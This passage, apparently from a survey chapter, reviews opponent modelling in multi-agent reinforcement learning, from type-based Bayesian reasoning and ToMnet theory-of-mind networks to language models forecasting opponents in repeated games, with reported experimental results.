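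Suppose an agent playing matching pennies has two opponent types on its list, one that shows heads 80% of the time and one that shows heads 30% of the time, and considers them equally likely. After three heads in a row, their weights are 0.8³ and 0.3³, so the first type has a probability of 95%. Albrecht and Stone say the method's main advantage is how quickly it learns. They also describe experiments by Barrett and colleagues in which several agents chase a target around a grid. The type-based agent could do well even when its list lacked its teammates' true types, as long as it included similar ones.

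An agent can also choose actions to learn about its opponent. Suppose the agent is again playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a discount factor of 0.96, and the opponent has cooperated in every round so far. The opponent might be playing tit-for-tat or cooperating unconditionally. The agent can find out by defecting once, then cooperating in the next round and seeing whether the opponent defects. This test lowers the agent's total from −25 to about −26 against tit-for-tat, but raises it to about −1 against an unconditional cooperator, which the agent can exploit from then on.

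The test is much less attractive if the opponent might be a player that never forgives a defection. Against such a player, the agent loses about 24 points by defecting once, because the opponent defects for the rest of the game. Albrecht and Stone cite a 1999 warning by Carmel and Markovitch that exploratory actions may influence the other agent in unintended ways. Unlike an agent that experiments at random, a type-based planner can account for this risk if the unforgiving player is on its list.

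A type can be any rule that maps the history of play to action probabilities, including a learning rule. A planner that looks far ahead against a learning type would account for its own effect on what the opponent learns. It would then be shaping the opponent, even though its designers had only given it a list of opponents to recognise.

### Networks that take in an opponent model

Deep learning removed the need to write the list by hand. He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2016), in *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave a Q-network two inputs, the state of the game and a summary of the opponent's behaviour. In their soccer game, the summary included how often the opponent had made each kind of move and what it had done last. One version of the network merges the two inputs and computes action values from the result. Another, a mixture of experts, computes several sets of values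 Qᵢ from the state and uses the summary to set their weights wᵢ:

Q(s, a) = Σᵢ wᵢ Qᵢ(s, a)

This resembles type-based reasoning, except that training produces the types. The loss is the usual squared error of Q-learning, so the network learns about the opponent only what helps it estimate reward. He and colleagues could add a second loss for predicting the opponent's action or style.

The network played grid soccer against a program that chose at random, before each game, whether to attack or defend. A goal was worth one point. Late in training, the mixture of experts averaged 0.675 points a game, the merged version 0.660, and a DQN without the opponent summary 0.616. Predicting the opponent explicitly helped the merged version a little and had no clear effect on the mixture of experts.

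A second test used quiz bowl, a contest in which players buzz in as soon as they think they know the answer. The summary covered how many questions an opponent had answered, how early they usually buzzed and how often they were wrong. The mixture of experts averaged 1.29 points a question, against 0.95 for the DQN without the summary. Its lead per question was widest against cautious players, who buzzed late, though few of the questions involved them. The opponents were logs of real people's buzzes, so the agent could not have changed how they played, whatever its objective.

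In *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Denton and colleagues, 2018), the agent uses its own policy as a model of the other agent. The policy network takes the state, the agent's own goal and an estimate of the other agent's goal, and returns action probabilities and a value. To infer the other agent's goal, the agent runs the same network from the other's position and adjusts the goal estimate to raise the probability of the action the other has just taken. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, and the agent usually makes ten adjustments after each action. The network's weights change only at the end of the episode, in response to reward.

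In one test, two agents with hidden target colours shared a reward for collecting coins of either target colour and a penalty for collecting coins of a third colour. Agents that predicted their partner's next action were right about half the time, but they collected as many coins of the third colour as of the partner's colour. Agents that inferred their partner's goal collected clearly more coins of the partner's colour. In a competitive game where two agents needed the same scarce ingredients, the goal-inferring agent won about 75–80% of the time against three rival designs. Its advantage was smaller in a game where one agent had to hold a door open for the other and each agent first had to learn both roles.

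Raileanu and colleagues found that the agent identified the other agent's goal in roughly 60–80% of episodes across the three games. The method assumes that the other agent would act as the modeling agent would with the same goal. Raileanu and colleagues left opponents that break this assumption, or that change strategy, to future work.

These designs also assume that the agent can see what the other agent does. *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht, 2020) requires this only during training. An encoder network compresses the agent's own observations and actions into an embedding, a short list of numbers. During training, a decoder tries to reconstruct the other agent's observations and actions from the embedding. The loss adds the squared error on the observations to the negative log-probability of the actions.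 The agent's policy takes the embedding as an extra input, and the designers discard the decoder after training.

The method, called LIAM, was tested in a cooperative, a competitive and a mixed game, with ten fixed policies for the other agents in each. In all three, it scored closer to an agent that could see everything the others saw and did than to an agent with no explicit model of the others. In the cooperative game, each agent must go to a landmark of its own colour but can see only its partner's colour, so the two have to exchange messages. After ten steps, LIAM identified its own colour and its partner's actions more than 90% of the time.

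The LIAM agent worked out its colour by sending messages and observing how its partner reacted. When Papoudakis and colleagues removed the agent's own actions from the encoder's input, its reward fell significantly. The agent therefore learned about its partner partly by influencing the partner's moves. The partner's policy stayed fixed throughout, so the agent could not influence how its partner learned.

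### Where recent work has taken these designs

Later work has kept most of these parts but changed what the networks predict and where people use them. According to *BRExIt* (2022), a successor merged the two modules of He and colleagues' network into one. *BRExIt* itself puts learned opponent models inside a tree search to help the agent look several moves ahead. Other work, including the theory-of-mind networks of Rabinowitz and colleagues, concentrates on the predictions themselves.

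*Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines several encoders, with targets such as the opponent's observations, future states and the agent's own future rewards. Policies using the combination matched or beat those using any single encoder in three of four environments, but one single encoder did better in the fourth, a small card game called Kuhn poker. A simple classifier given only the future-reward embedding identified the opponent far more often than chance. This supports the 2016 hypothesis of He and colleagues that learning to predict reward would teach a network about its opponents. *Towards Learning Representations of Policies in Two-Player Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) also evaluates an embedding mainly by how well it predicts payoffs, whereas earlier work used how well it reproduced the opponent's actions.

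*Hierarchical Belief Modeling for Zero-Shot Opponent Adaptation in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Navigation* (2026) brings back type-based reasoning, now with neural networks. It trains four sub-policies for aggressive, defensive, territorial and economic styles of play. The agent updates the probability of each opponent type between matches and mixes the sub-policies in proportion to these probabilities. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) applies LIAM's encoder–decoder pattern to computer network defence, where a defender rarely sees the attacker's actions directly. Its encoder takes the defender's recent observations and actions as input, and the agent recomputes the embedding as it simulates possible futures.

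*Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) removes the game simulation that PSRO uses to fill its payoff table, and *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) has language models generate PSRO's policies as readable code. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026), a language model forecasts the opponent's behaviour by imitating its average past behaviour.

### Why a slightly wrong model can be costly

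In matching pennies, an agent that predicts heads with probability 0.49 when the true probability is 0.51 picks the wrong side but loses only 0.02 points a round. The loss can be far greater in other games.

In the penalty game with k = −100, an agent might expect its partner to play action 1 with probability 0.95 and action 3 with probability 0.05. Its best response is then action 1, with an expected reward of 4.5. If the forecast is off by only ten percentage points, so that the true probabilities are 0.85 and 0.15, action 1 averages −6.5, while the cautious action 2 would earn 0.

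A model can also fit its data perfectly and still lead to a poor response. Suppose an agent and a tit-for-tat player have cooperated for a long time, and the agent models the player by counting its past actions. The count contains only cooperation, so the best response to the model is to always defect. Against the real player, this earns far less than continued cooperation, because tit-for-tat answers defection with defection, and the data contains no examples of how it responds to defection. A best response often leads to unfamiliar situations like this because it departs from the behaviour that produced the data.

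Bayesian updating does not solve the problem if the true opponent is missing from the list. Suppose the list contains the two earlier types, which show heads 80% and 30% of the time, but the real opponent shows heads 55% of the time. After a typical 100 rounds, with 55 heads and 45 tails, the odds favour the 30% type by about 11 to 1, and with more data the agent becomes nearly certain of that type. It plays tails, expecting to win 0.4 points a round, but loses 0.1 on average. Simple counting would have led it to play heads and win 0.1.

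The soccer experiment shows how lopsided the cost can be. He and colleagues trained separate DQN agents against only the attacking or only the defending program, and then tested them against both:

| Opponent in the test | Trained on attacker only | Trained on defender only | Trained on both, no opponent summary | Trained on both, mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacker** | 0.897 | −0.272 | 0.811 | 0.870 |
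| **Defender** | 0.480 | 0.504 | 0.498 | 0.486 |

An agent that prepares only for a defender earns 0.024 points more against a defender than an agent that prepares only for an attacker, but 1.169 points less against an attacker.

Much subtler differences between opponents can also matter. Lanctot and colleagues trained pairs of independent learners in laser tag, a game in which agents score by hitting each other with a beam of light. They repeated the training with different random seeds and paired agents from separate runs. On three maps, the pairs' combined reward fell by 34%, 63% and 72%. The new partners had been trained the same way, but each agent had adapted to the habits of its original partner. Agents trained with deep cognitive hierarchies, which had trained against a range of policies, lost between 5.5% and 15%. In an apple-gathering game that required little coordination, even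 the independent learners lost almost nothing.

LIAM's reported scores don't measure this risk, because it was tested against the same ten policies it had trained against. One way to reduce the risk is to limit how much the agent relies on its model. *StratFormer* (2026) starts from a policy close to equilibrium and learns to move towards a best response, going further against opponents that are easier to exploit. It stays close to the safer starting policy against near-equilibrium opponents, because there is little to gain from exploiting them.

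## Theory-of-mind networks that predict behaviour and beliefs

Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for people's ability to represent what others want, believe and intend. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network called ToMnet to build such models of agents from behaviour alone. ToMnet predicts what an agent will do next from its movements around a small maze. Unlike the opponent models in the previous section, which all helped some agent earn more reward, ToMnet chooses no actions and is trained only to predict accurately.

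### How ToMnet makes a forecast

ToMnet has three parts, which learn together:

- The character net reads some of the agent's past episodes. It turns each one into a short list of numbers and adds the lists up to form a character embedding.
- The mental state net reads the current episode so far, together with the character embedding, and produces a second embedding that describes the agent's present state of mind.
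- The prediction net takes both embeddings and the current layout of the maze. It returns the probability of each next action, the probability that the agent will take each object before the episode ends, and a map of where the agent will spend its time.

Researchers call this map a successor representation. A square's score is the sum of γᵏ over every future step k at which the agent stands on that square, scaled so that all the scores add up to 1. A small γ gives a map of the next few steps, and a γ near 1 covers most of the episode.

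The training loss for actions is again the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the action taken. The losses for objects and positions work similarly, and all three have equal weight.

In each training example, ToMnet receives a few past episodes of an unlabelled agent and makes predictions about a new episode. Because the agents keep changing, it has to learn what they have in common and how to adjust its predictions after seeing a little of one agent's behaviour, rather than memorise one agent's habits. This is meta-learning, or learning how to learn. In Bayesian terms, the network's weights hold a prior over agents, and the embeddings hold what it has inferred about the current agent. This resembles type-based reasoning, except that ToMnet learns from a population of agents and needs no written list of types.

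### A check against exact Bayesian inference

Rabinowitz and colleagues could calculate the best possible forecast in their simplest experiment. Agents in an 11-by-11 grid chose among five actions (moving in one of four directions or staying put) with fixed probabilities that didn't depend on their position. Each agent's probabilities were drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter α. ToMnet trained on 1,000 agents for each value of α, and was given between zero and ten of an agent's past actions before predicting another action by the same agent.

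If an agent has taken an action n times in N observations, the exact forecast for that action is (α + n)/(5α + N). This is the counting formula of fictitious play, with α as the initial weight on each action. When α is 0.01, most agents take the same action nearly every time, so a single move to the left should raise the forecast for "left" from 20% to 96%. When α is 3, the agents are much less predictable, and the same move should raise it only to 25%. ToMnet's forecasts came close to the exact values. It had learned from the population the initial weights that a fictitious player must assume.

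ToMnet's learned prior is accurate only to the extent that new agents resemble the training population. A ToMnet trained on one value of α made worse predictions about agents drawn with another. Training on a mixture of α values reduced this problem. If half the agents have α = 0.01 and half have α = 3, seeing an agent take two different actions should multiply the odds that it belongs to the less predictable α = 3 group by about 20. ToMnet learned to make this kind of adjustment.

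### Goals, costs and habits

The next agents had goals in mazes that each contained four objects, and taking one object ended the episode. Every agent strongly preferred one object, lost 0.01 reward for each move and planned the best route. After watching one full episode, ToMnet could predict which object the agent would head for in a new maze. Even without seeing any past episodes, it did better than chance, because any agent of this kind will leave a corner, or take the only object it can reach.

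Rabinowitz and colleagues then raised the penalty for moving to 0.5 for a fifth of the agents. No object was worth more than 1, so these agents generally took the nearest one. If ToMnet was shown an agent making a long detour to the orange object, it predicted that the agent would go to the orange object again from anywhere in a new maze. If the agent had taken a nearby green object, ToMnet mostly predicted that it would take whatever was close.

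A harder test used agents that had learned their policies by deep reinforcement learning. They earned the most by visiting a subgoal first and then taking their preferred object. There were three kinds:

- blind agents with memory, which received only their own last action and reward;
- sighted agents without memory, which saw a 5-by-5 window around themselves;
- sighted agents with memory.

Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet on 120 of these agents and tested it on another 120. Each set was less varied than 120 separately trained agents would be, because it came from only 30 networks. They made four agents from each network by relabelling the objects, so that an agent that had preferred blue would prefer pink, for example.

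To measure what each part of ToMnet contributed, they trained versions without the character net, the mental state net or both. These are the losses on the test agents, where lower is better:

| Version of ToMnet | Next action | Objects taken | Future positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prediction net only** | 1.12 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
| **With mental state net** | 0.98 | 0.30 | 2.29 |
| **With character net** | 0.86 | 0.16 | 2.21 |
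| **With both** | 0.73 | 0.14 | 2.04 |

A loss of 1.12 on the next action means ToMnet typically gave the correct action a probability of about 33%, and a loss of 0.73 means about 48%. The character net accounts for most of the improvement in predicting objects, as expected when an agent's favourite object never changes.

Using the wrong character embedding made predictions worse than using none. When Rabinowitz and colleagues gave the full network embeddings that belonged to other agents, its next-action loss rose to 1.69, higher than the 1.61 that results from assigning equal probability to all five actions.

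Rabinowitz and colleagues also looked for structure in the embeddings. They found little at first, so they added a penalty on the amount of information an embedding could carry. ToMnet then used two of the eight numbers in the character embedding for the kind of agent and two for its favourite object, and left the other four unused. The sighted agents without memory also fell into two unexpected clusters. Rabinowitz and colleagues compared ToMnet's predictions for the two and worked out that one group explored mazes by keeping a wall on its right and the other on its left, a difference that was not labelled in the training data.

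### The false-belief test

An agent acts on what it believes, which may differ from what is true. Psychologists test whether children understand this with the Sally–Anne test. The child watches a character put an object somewhere and leave, and then someone else moves the object. To predict correctly where the character will look for it, the child has to ignore the move, which the character did not see.

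Rabinowitz and colleagues built a version of this test in the maze. An agent with a 5-by-5 window saw its favourite object, then had to walk away from it to reach the subgoal. When the agent arrived, the other objects, including the favourite, sometimes swapped places. If the favourite had been within two squares, the agent saw it move and became much less likely to turn back. If it had been further away, the agent headed back as if the objects had not moved.

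ToMnet's input included the whole maze and every swap, yet it predicted both reactions correctly. It did so again in ordinary test mazes, except that it predicted a small effect of distant swaps on an agent's next step when there was none. When ToMnet was trained on agents with windows of different sizes, it also inferred from past episodes how far each agent could see.

Surprisingly, a ToMnet trained only in mazes without swaps made predictions that followed the same pattern, even though it had never observed an agent misled in this way. A plausible explanation is that it had learned which squares could affect an agent's next step. That would be enough to pass the test, since an unseen swap changes only squares that don't matter to the agent yet. Rabinowitz and colleagues concluded that this kind of understanding can arise simply from observing competent agents that see only part of their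 world, and didn't attribute it to anything special about the architecture.

The last version of ToMnet predicted beliefs directly. The maze agents learned to report, at every step, how likely each object was to be on each of the 121 squares or missing altogether. ToMnet then learned to predict these reports from the agents' movements. It correctly predicted that agents with a narrower view of the maze would hold more false beliefs. However, it needed the true reports to train on, which are rarely available outside a laboratory, and no network could learn to predict another agent's beliefs about everything. The reports also came from the same memory that guided the agents' actions, but had no effect on those actions.

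Krasnytskyi and Cuzzolin are more sceptical about what such tests show. Their paper, in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025), describes a re-implementation called ToMnet-N, which predicts one action at a time in more varied mazes. It did well on a false-belief test, but they attribute this mainly to pattern recognition, because about a tenth of its training data was false-belief scenarios. They also point out that such networks need millions of examples, while young children pass easily.

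The point about training data does not apply to the ToMnet trained without swaps. The broader objection is harder to dismiss, because a rule about which squares matter to an agent is itself a pattern. In familiar mazes, a network that has learned this rule would make the same forecasts as one that represents beliefs. Their forecasts might differ where the rule fails, for instance if a second agent could tell the first about a swap it had not seen.

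*Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks* (2025) describes a later network that learned only about simple beliefs, such as what Anne thinks, and then generalised to nested ones, such as what Sally thinks Anne thinks.

### Where ToMnet assumes a stationary agent

Every agent that ToMnet observes has finished learning and acts alone in its maze. An agent may keep memory within an episode, but that memory resets before the next one. ToMnet can therefore treat all of an agent's past episodes as examples of a single fixed policy.

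The character embedding depends on this assumption. Because it is a plain sum, it ignores the order of the episodes, just as the counts in fictitious play ignore the order of past actions. If an agent's favourite object changes, the episodes from before the change still count as much as those after it.

The mental state net does respond to the order of events, but only within the current episode. That could be enough to predict some kinds of learning. For example, the sequence models that Weis and colleagues trained adapt to their partner during an episode while their network weights stay fixed, and a ToMnet trained on many such agents might learn to predict how they adapt. The character embedding would still not capture any change from one episode to the next.

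A different way of adding up observations could help. Mahdavian and Diehl Martinez (2018), in *Theory of Machine Networks*, adapted ToMnet to predict how cars in a racing simulator respond to the throttle, brakes and steering. Their network updates its long-term embedding m from each new short-term embedding s by the rule

m ← βm + γs

where the network learns β and γ during training (γ is not a discount factor here). If β is below 1, old observations gradually fade. Mahdavian and Diehl Martinez wanted a model that could run in real time, but fading would also let an embedding follow an agent that changes slowly. Their network predicted 12 unfamiliar cars almost as accurately as the 42 it had trained on. A car does not learn from its driver, though, so this was not a test with learning agents.

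ToMnet takes no actions and never interacts with the agents it predicts, so its predictions don't need to account for any effect it has on them. Rabinowitz and colleagues said an important next step was to put ToMnet inside an agent that has to act.

### Agents that change what others know

*Symmetric Machine Theory of Mind* (Sclar, Neubig and Bisk, 2022) introduces SymmToM, a game in which every agent observes, moves, speaks and listens. Three or four agents share a grid, and each starts with some pieces of information. On every turn, an agent can move one square and say one piece. Agents can see the whole grid but hear only their immediate neighbours. A speaker earns a reward when a listener did not already know the piece. An agent that has collected every piece can return to its base for a large reward, and then forgets what the others told it.

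To do well, an agent has to keep track of who knows what. Sclar and colleagues did not use a ToMnet for this. They gave each agent a table of which pieces every other agent knew, which it updated after each turn:

- When the agent speaks, it marks everyone within earshot as knowing the piece.
- When it hears another agent speak, it does the same for everyone near that speaker.
- When two agents meet out of earshot, it has to guess what they said. A cautious version assumes they said nothing, a greedy version assumes each said whatever its listeners most lacked, and a third version learns to estimate the probabilities.

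Sclar and colleagues compared these agents with a standard learner that had no memory and with an "oracle" that always knew exactly what everyone knew. They also wrote a simple routine by hand, in which the agents gather in the middle of the grid and each cycles through the pieces it knows, one a turn, until it has them all and goes to its base. The average rewards for four agents on a 6-by-6 grid were:

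| Agents | 4 pieces | 12 pieces |
|---|---|---|
| **No memory** | 34 | 13 |
| **Cautious table** | 40 | 25 |
| **Greedy table** | 34 | 26 |
| **Learned estimates** | 36 | 14 |
| **Oracle** | 70 | 32 |
| **Hand-written routine** | 60 | 74 |

Tracking what others know helped most when there was more to track. But with 12 pieces, even the oracle earned less than half as much as the hand-written routine. Its agents had perfect information about one another but did not learn to use it well.

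Sclar and colleagues also used short scenes to test specific abilities. When an agent had to remember what it had heard or infer a conversation it had missed, no version succeeded more than a quarter of the time. Success rates were around 70–75% in a scene that required reasoning about what one agent believed about another. The learner without memory succeeded 74% of the time, so that scene probably did not measure the intended ability.

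Unlike ToMnet, an agent in SymmToM has to predict how its own actions will affect others. It chooses what to say partly based on how this will change a listener's knowledge, and its table records the result. The agent therefore influences others within an episode. The agents also learn alongside one another during training, but the table doesn't track how another agent's policy will change.

### ToMnets inside teammates

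*ToMCAT* (Sequeira, Sadhu and Gervasio, 2025) took the step that Rabinowitz and colleagues had proposed. Its agent plays a version of *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks make and deliver onion soup. A ToMnet predicts the teammate's next action and what the teammate finds rewarding. A second network uses the ToMnet's embeddings to generate a plan for both cooks, and generates a new plan when events depart from the current one.

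A teammate's behaviour depends on who it is working with, so Sequeira and colleagues also gave the ToMnet a new input, the role its own agent was playing. The training data came from seven roles, including a cook, a server and an agent that follows its teammate around. The researchers trained a pair of reinforcement learners for each of the 21 combinations of different roles and recorded 1,000 episodes of each pair.

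In the tests, ToMCAT worked with one of these trained agents. In some tests Sequeira and colleagues supplied four past episodes showing how that kind of teammate behaved, and in others ToMCAT had to learn about its teammate as it played. The average scores over 500 episodes were:

| Team | With past episodes | Without past episodes |
|---|---|---|
| **Planner that knows only its own role** | 14.2 | 14.2 |
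| **Planner with ToMnet embeddings** | 23.5 | 12.5 |
| **Two reinforcement learners** | 42.0 (trained together) | 10.4 (paired at random) |

The ToMnet helped when it had a record of the teammate's past episodes, though the team still scored far less than a pair that had trained together. Without a record, it had no measurable benefit, even though it could still infer the teammate's role reasonably well during play, eventually giving the correct role an average probability of up to 0.89. Sequeira and colleagues suggest that this came too late for the team to coordinate well, and that the networks were unprepared to work without a record because they had always received four past episodes in training. All the training data also came from pairs that had learned together, so it contained few examples of teammates failing to coordinate.

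Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, used similar predictions to choose among policies trained in advance. They divided ten training partners into groups according to how well they played with one another, and trained a best response to each group, because a single policy trained with many partners often learns behaviour that works only tolerably with all of them. They also trained a network for each group to predict its members' intentions, such as picking up an onion, and a general network on all the groups together. During a game, the agent finds the group network whose predictions are closest to the general network's and plays the best response for that group.

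Ni and colleagues tested this method in seven *Overcooked* kitchens with ten unfamiliar partners. It equalled or beat a single best response in six kitchens when the agents could see the whole kitchen, and in all seven when they could see only part of it. In the hardest kitchen, its lead grew as the researchers added training partners, up to 75. Only one rival method did at least as well at picking the move that a partner's original teammate would have made, though it scored lower on average. That rival chose among trained policies by Bayesian updating, much as in type-based reasoning.

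The unfamiliar partners in Ni and colleagues' experiments followed fixed policies, as did ToMCAT's teammates, though Ni and colleagues hope that such agents will also cope with partners that change. Leroy-Stone addresses changing partners more directly in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by proposing an agent that imagines possible futures using separate representations of its surroundings and its teammate. Leroy-Stone argues that this design could reduce the difficulties that arise when several agents learn at once, but it is still a concept without experimental results.

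## Language models as predictors of their opponents

A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. It can play a game without further training if its prompt contains the rules, the record of past rounds and a request for a move. It can use what it learned from text, whereas ToMnet had to be trained on thousands of episodes of maze behaviour before it could predict anything. But a language model may answer a request for a move without predicting what its opponent will do.

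Designers can require a prediction by splitting the decision into steps. The model predicts the opponent's next action, works out the best response to that prediction, and plays it. *Position* (2024), a critique of theory-of-mind tests for language models, describes a prompt that repeats the model's prediction and asks which option is best if the prediction is right.

### Asking for a forecast first

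In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues tested this approach on GPT-4 in ten-round games. In their battle of the sexes, two players score only when they choose the same option, which earns 10 points for the player who prefers it and 7 for the other. GPT-4's partner alternated between the options, but GPT-4 chose its own favourite every time, so it scored in only half the rounds and earned 50 points. Alternating in step with its partner would have earned it 85.

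When Akata and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict its partner's move each round, it got the pattern right from round 5 onwards, and from round 3 when it was only watching the game. But it did not use this ability when choosing its own moves. Once they made it predict before every move, it began alternating its choices in round 5.

Using forecasts better does not always lead to cooperation. In a prisoner's dilemma, Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 that its opponent would defect once and otherwise cooperate. GPT-4 defected in every round, which earns the most points against such an opponent.

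In another experiment, 195 people played both games against GPT-4, with or without the forecasting step. People who faced the forecasting version coordinated more often in the battle of the sexes and scored higher. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation was slightly more common, but scores did not clearly differ. Some later models coordinate better than GPT-4. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 approached perfect coordination in the battle of the sexes by the end of repeated play.

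A forecasting step can raise a model's score even when the forecasts are poor. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used a game in which an employee works or shirks while an employer decides whether to inspect. The language model played the employee for 150 rounds against a program that adapted to its choices. In the forecasting version, the model only predicted the employer's choice, and the researchers used that prediction to select the best response.

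All three models tested with and without the forecasting step earned more with it. DeepSeek's average rose from 0.36 to 0.50 a round and GPT-4.1's from 0.37 to 0.56, about the same as the human average of 0.55. But only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer better than chance. DeepSeek's forecasts were about as accurate as random guesses, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's were less accurate. The models probably earned more because they became harder to predict. Without the forecasting step, DeepSeek shirked in almost every round, which an adaptive employer can easily punish. With it, DeepSeek changed its action in 39% of rounds.

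GPT-5 matched the human players without being told to forecast, and beat them at rock-paper-scissors. Sohail and colleagues fitted several decision rules to its play as the employee, and the best fit was a rule in which a player anticipates how its own choices will affect the opponent's. If GPT-5 used this rule, it was doing more than predicting its opponent. However, the rule underestimated how often GPT-5 switched actions, and even a rule that fits GPT-5's choices may not describe how it made them.

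### Hide-and-seek against opponents with known beliefs

Scores alone therefore don't measure how well a model predicts its opponent. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) measured prediction separately in *Beyond Successful Play*, using opponents whose exact beliefs and action probabilities they could read from a simulator.

The game is a renamed version of matching pennies, with two numbered actions in place of heads and tails. The seeker wins when the actions match and the hider wins when they differ. The main opponents were programs of increasing sophistication. The simplest, ToM0, learns which action the other player tends to choose. ToM1 and ToM2 also model how a simpler learner would adapt to them. Three other opponents followed basic rules, such as repeating an action after a win and changing it after a loss.

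For each pairing in live play, the language model played 20 matches of 50 rounds without being told what kind of opponent it faced. Xie and colleagues scored three things:

- the payoff, which can range from −50 to 50 a match;
- the action forecast, compared with the true probability that the opponent would choose action 1;
- the belief report, compared with the probability that the opponent itself gave to the model choosing action 1.

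They measured the last two by mean squared error and compared them with always answering 0.5. In this game, large forecasting errors may not affect the payoff. If the true probability is 0.55, forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 lead to the same best response, but their squared errors are 0.0016 and 0.19.

Larger models did not reliably earn more. Against ToM2, the smallest Qwen2.5 model in the main comparison lost 4.9 points a match as seeker, while one 24 times its size lost 13.0. Asking models to predict the opponent and identify a best response before moving helped in some cases. It raised GPT-5.4's payoff against ToM2 by 9.0 points a match as hider, but by only 1.7 as seeker, a gain that could be due to chance. Against the opponent that repeats winning actions, a mid-sized Qwen2.5 model did about 27 to 32 points worse with these steps, although other differences between the runs may explain part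 of the drop.

A language model can also forecast its opponent's behavior but fail to work out the best response to that forecast. In one set of seeker games, an untrained Qwen2.5-7B named the correct best response to its own forecast in only 394 of 1,000 decisions. Its final move always matched the response it had named, so the errors came from working out the response.

Xie and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B on recorded games labelled with the best reply to the opponent's actual move. Playing seeker against ToM2, the model lost 13.5 points a match before this training and won 2.3 afterwards. Its average loss as hider fell from 14.4 points to 1.2. Another version, which was also trained to write out its prediction, improved in both roles too. But on six short recorded matches, that version's forecasts and belief reports were both less accurate than always answering 0.5.

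Training directly on the opponent's action probabilities worked much better, provided the model also received the opponent's type, settings and starting values. The table gives the main errors. The tests used different matches, so each result should be compared only with the constant guess in the same row:

| Model and task | Mean squared error | Always answering 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen trained on moves, forecasting actions** | 0.131 | 0.052 |
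| **Qwen trained on moves, reporting beliefs** | 0.016 | 0.011 |
| **Qwen trained on probabilities and given opponent details, forecasting actions** | 0.010 | 0.059 |
| **GPT-5.4 given only the history, reporting beliefs** | 0.027 | 0.013 |

The probability-trained model relied heavily on the opponent details. In a fresh set of matches, withholding them raised its error from 0.012 to 0.052, so a typical forecast missed by about 23 percentage points instead of about 11. When the model had only the history, its error fell to 0.034 after further training in which half the examples lacked the details, compared with 0.049 after the same amount of training with the details always present. Forecasts of ToM1 and ToM2 improved, while forecasts of ToM0 got worse.

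GPT-5.4 had a similar difficulty. When Xie and colleagues gave it the opponent's exact update rules, its forecasts were almost perfect on 52 of 54 decisions. With only the history, its forecast error was 0.064, and asking it to also report the opponent's belief brought no clear improvement (0.059). A predictor trained on other matches reached 0.019 from the same histories. Training gave that predictor an advantage, but its lower error shows that the histories contained useful information GPT-5.4 had missed.

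In another test on 54 decisions, Xie and colleagues replaced GPT-5.4's own estimate of the opponent's belief with the correct one. The model's forecast error fell from 0.043 to 0.015, and it chose the best action 52 times instead of 36. Beliefs copied from other matches led to worse choices than the model's own estimates, so the improvement came from the belief's accuracy and not just from being supplied with a belief.

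Using a correct belief is fairly easy in this game. A seeker that expects its opponent to choose action 1 will tend to choose action 1 itself, so knowing its belief is nearly enough to predict its next move. Inferring the belief from past moves is harder. The tests were also small and used recorded matches, where the model's answers could not affect what the opponent did next. Xie and colleagues have yet to test the probability-trained versions in live play, where every move also changes what the opponent believes.

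### Newer models and nested beliefs

Models released since GPT-5.4 still make many mistakes about nested beliefs, at least in stories. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests models with questions such as where Amy thinks Ben thinks an object is. Many older tests allow a shortcut, because everyone in the story may have learned the answer from the same event. In one well-known test, only 2.5% of the fourth-level questions required a separate event for each level of belief. All 1,000 questions in *Beyond Belief Nesting* meet this requirement.

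When asked for a direct answer, GPT-6 Sol was right 92% of the time at the first level (one person's belief), 62% at the second (a belief about another person's belief) and 32.5% at the fourth. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 69.5%, 33% and 16% on the same three levels. Extended reasoning improved accuracy considerably. With it, four models averaged 60.5% at the fourth level on the questions based on prose stories. People were right 6.7% of the time at the fourth level, though they could not reread the stories.

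The models did better when they only had to record who saw or heard what, and a program worked out the nested beliefs from that record. With extended reasoning, this method raised the average at the fourth level to 83%. The questions were about stories, so they don't measure how well the models would predict an opponent in a game. But the results suggest that GPT-5.4 was not the only model that had trouble inferring beliefs.

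### Building the opponent model outside the prompt

Some designers give the language model more structure than an instruction to predict first. *SOM* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has it build a causal graph, with arrows running from what the opponent can observe, through its possible beliefs, to its action. At first, every observation points straight to the action. After each move, the language model suggests what reasoning might have led to it, and the system adds those intermediate steps to the graph, keeping only the ones that come up most often. To predict an action, the language model works through the graph one step at a time, guided by examples of earlier reasoning that correctly predicted the same opponent.

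Cao and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o in three games. In one, each player picks a number from 1 to 100, and whoever comes closest to 80% of the average wins. Their agent won 53% of the time on average, compared with 45% for the best alternative prompting method. In an auction game it survived 7.8 rounds, compared with 7.1.

When the parts of the system were added one by one in the number game, a graph with only direct arrows cut the forecast error from 43% to 30% and raised the win rate from 4% to 19%. Adding the intermediate steps cut the error only slightly further, to 27%, but raised the win rate to 51%. A small gain in accuracy can change the outcome because only the closest guess wins.

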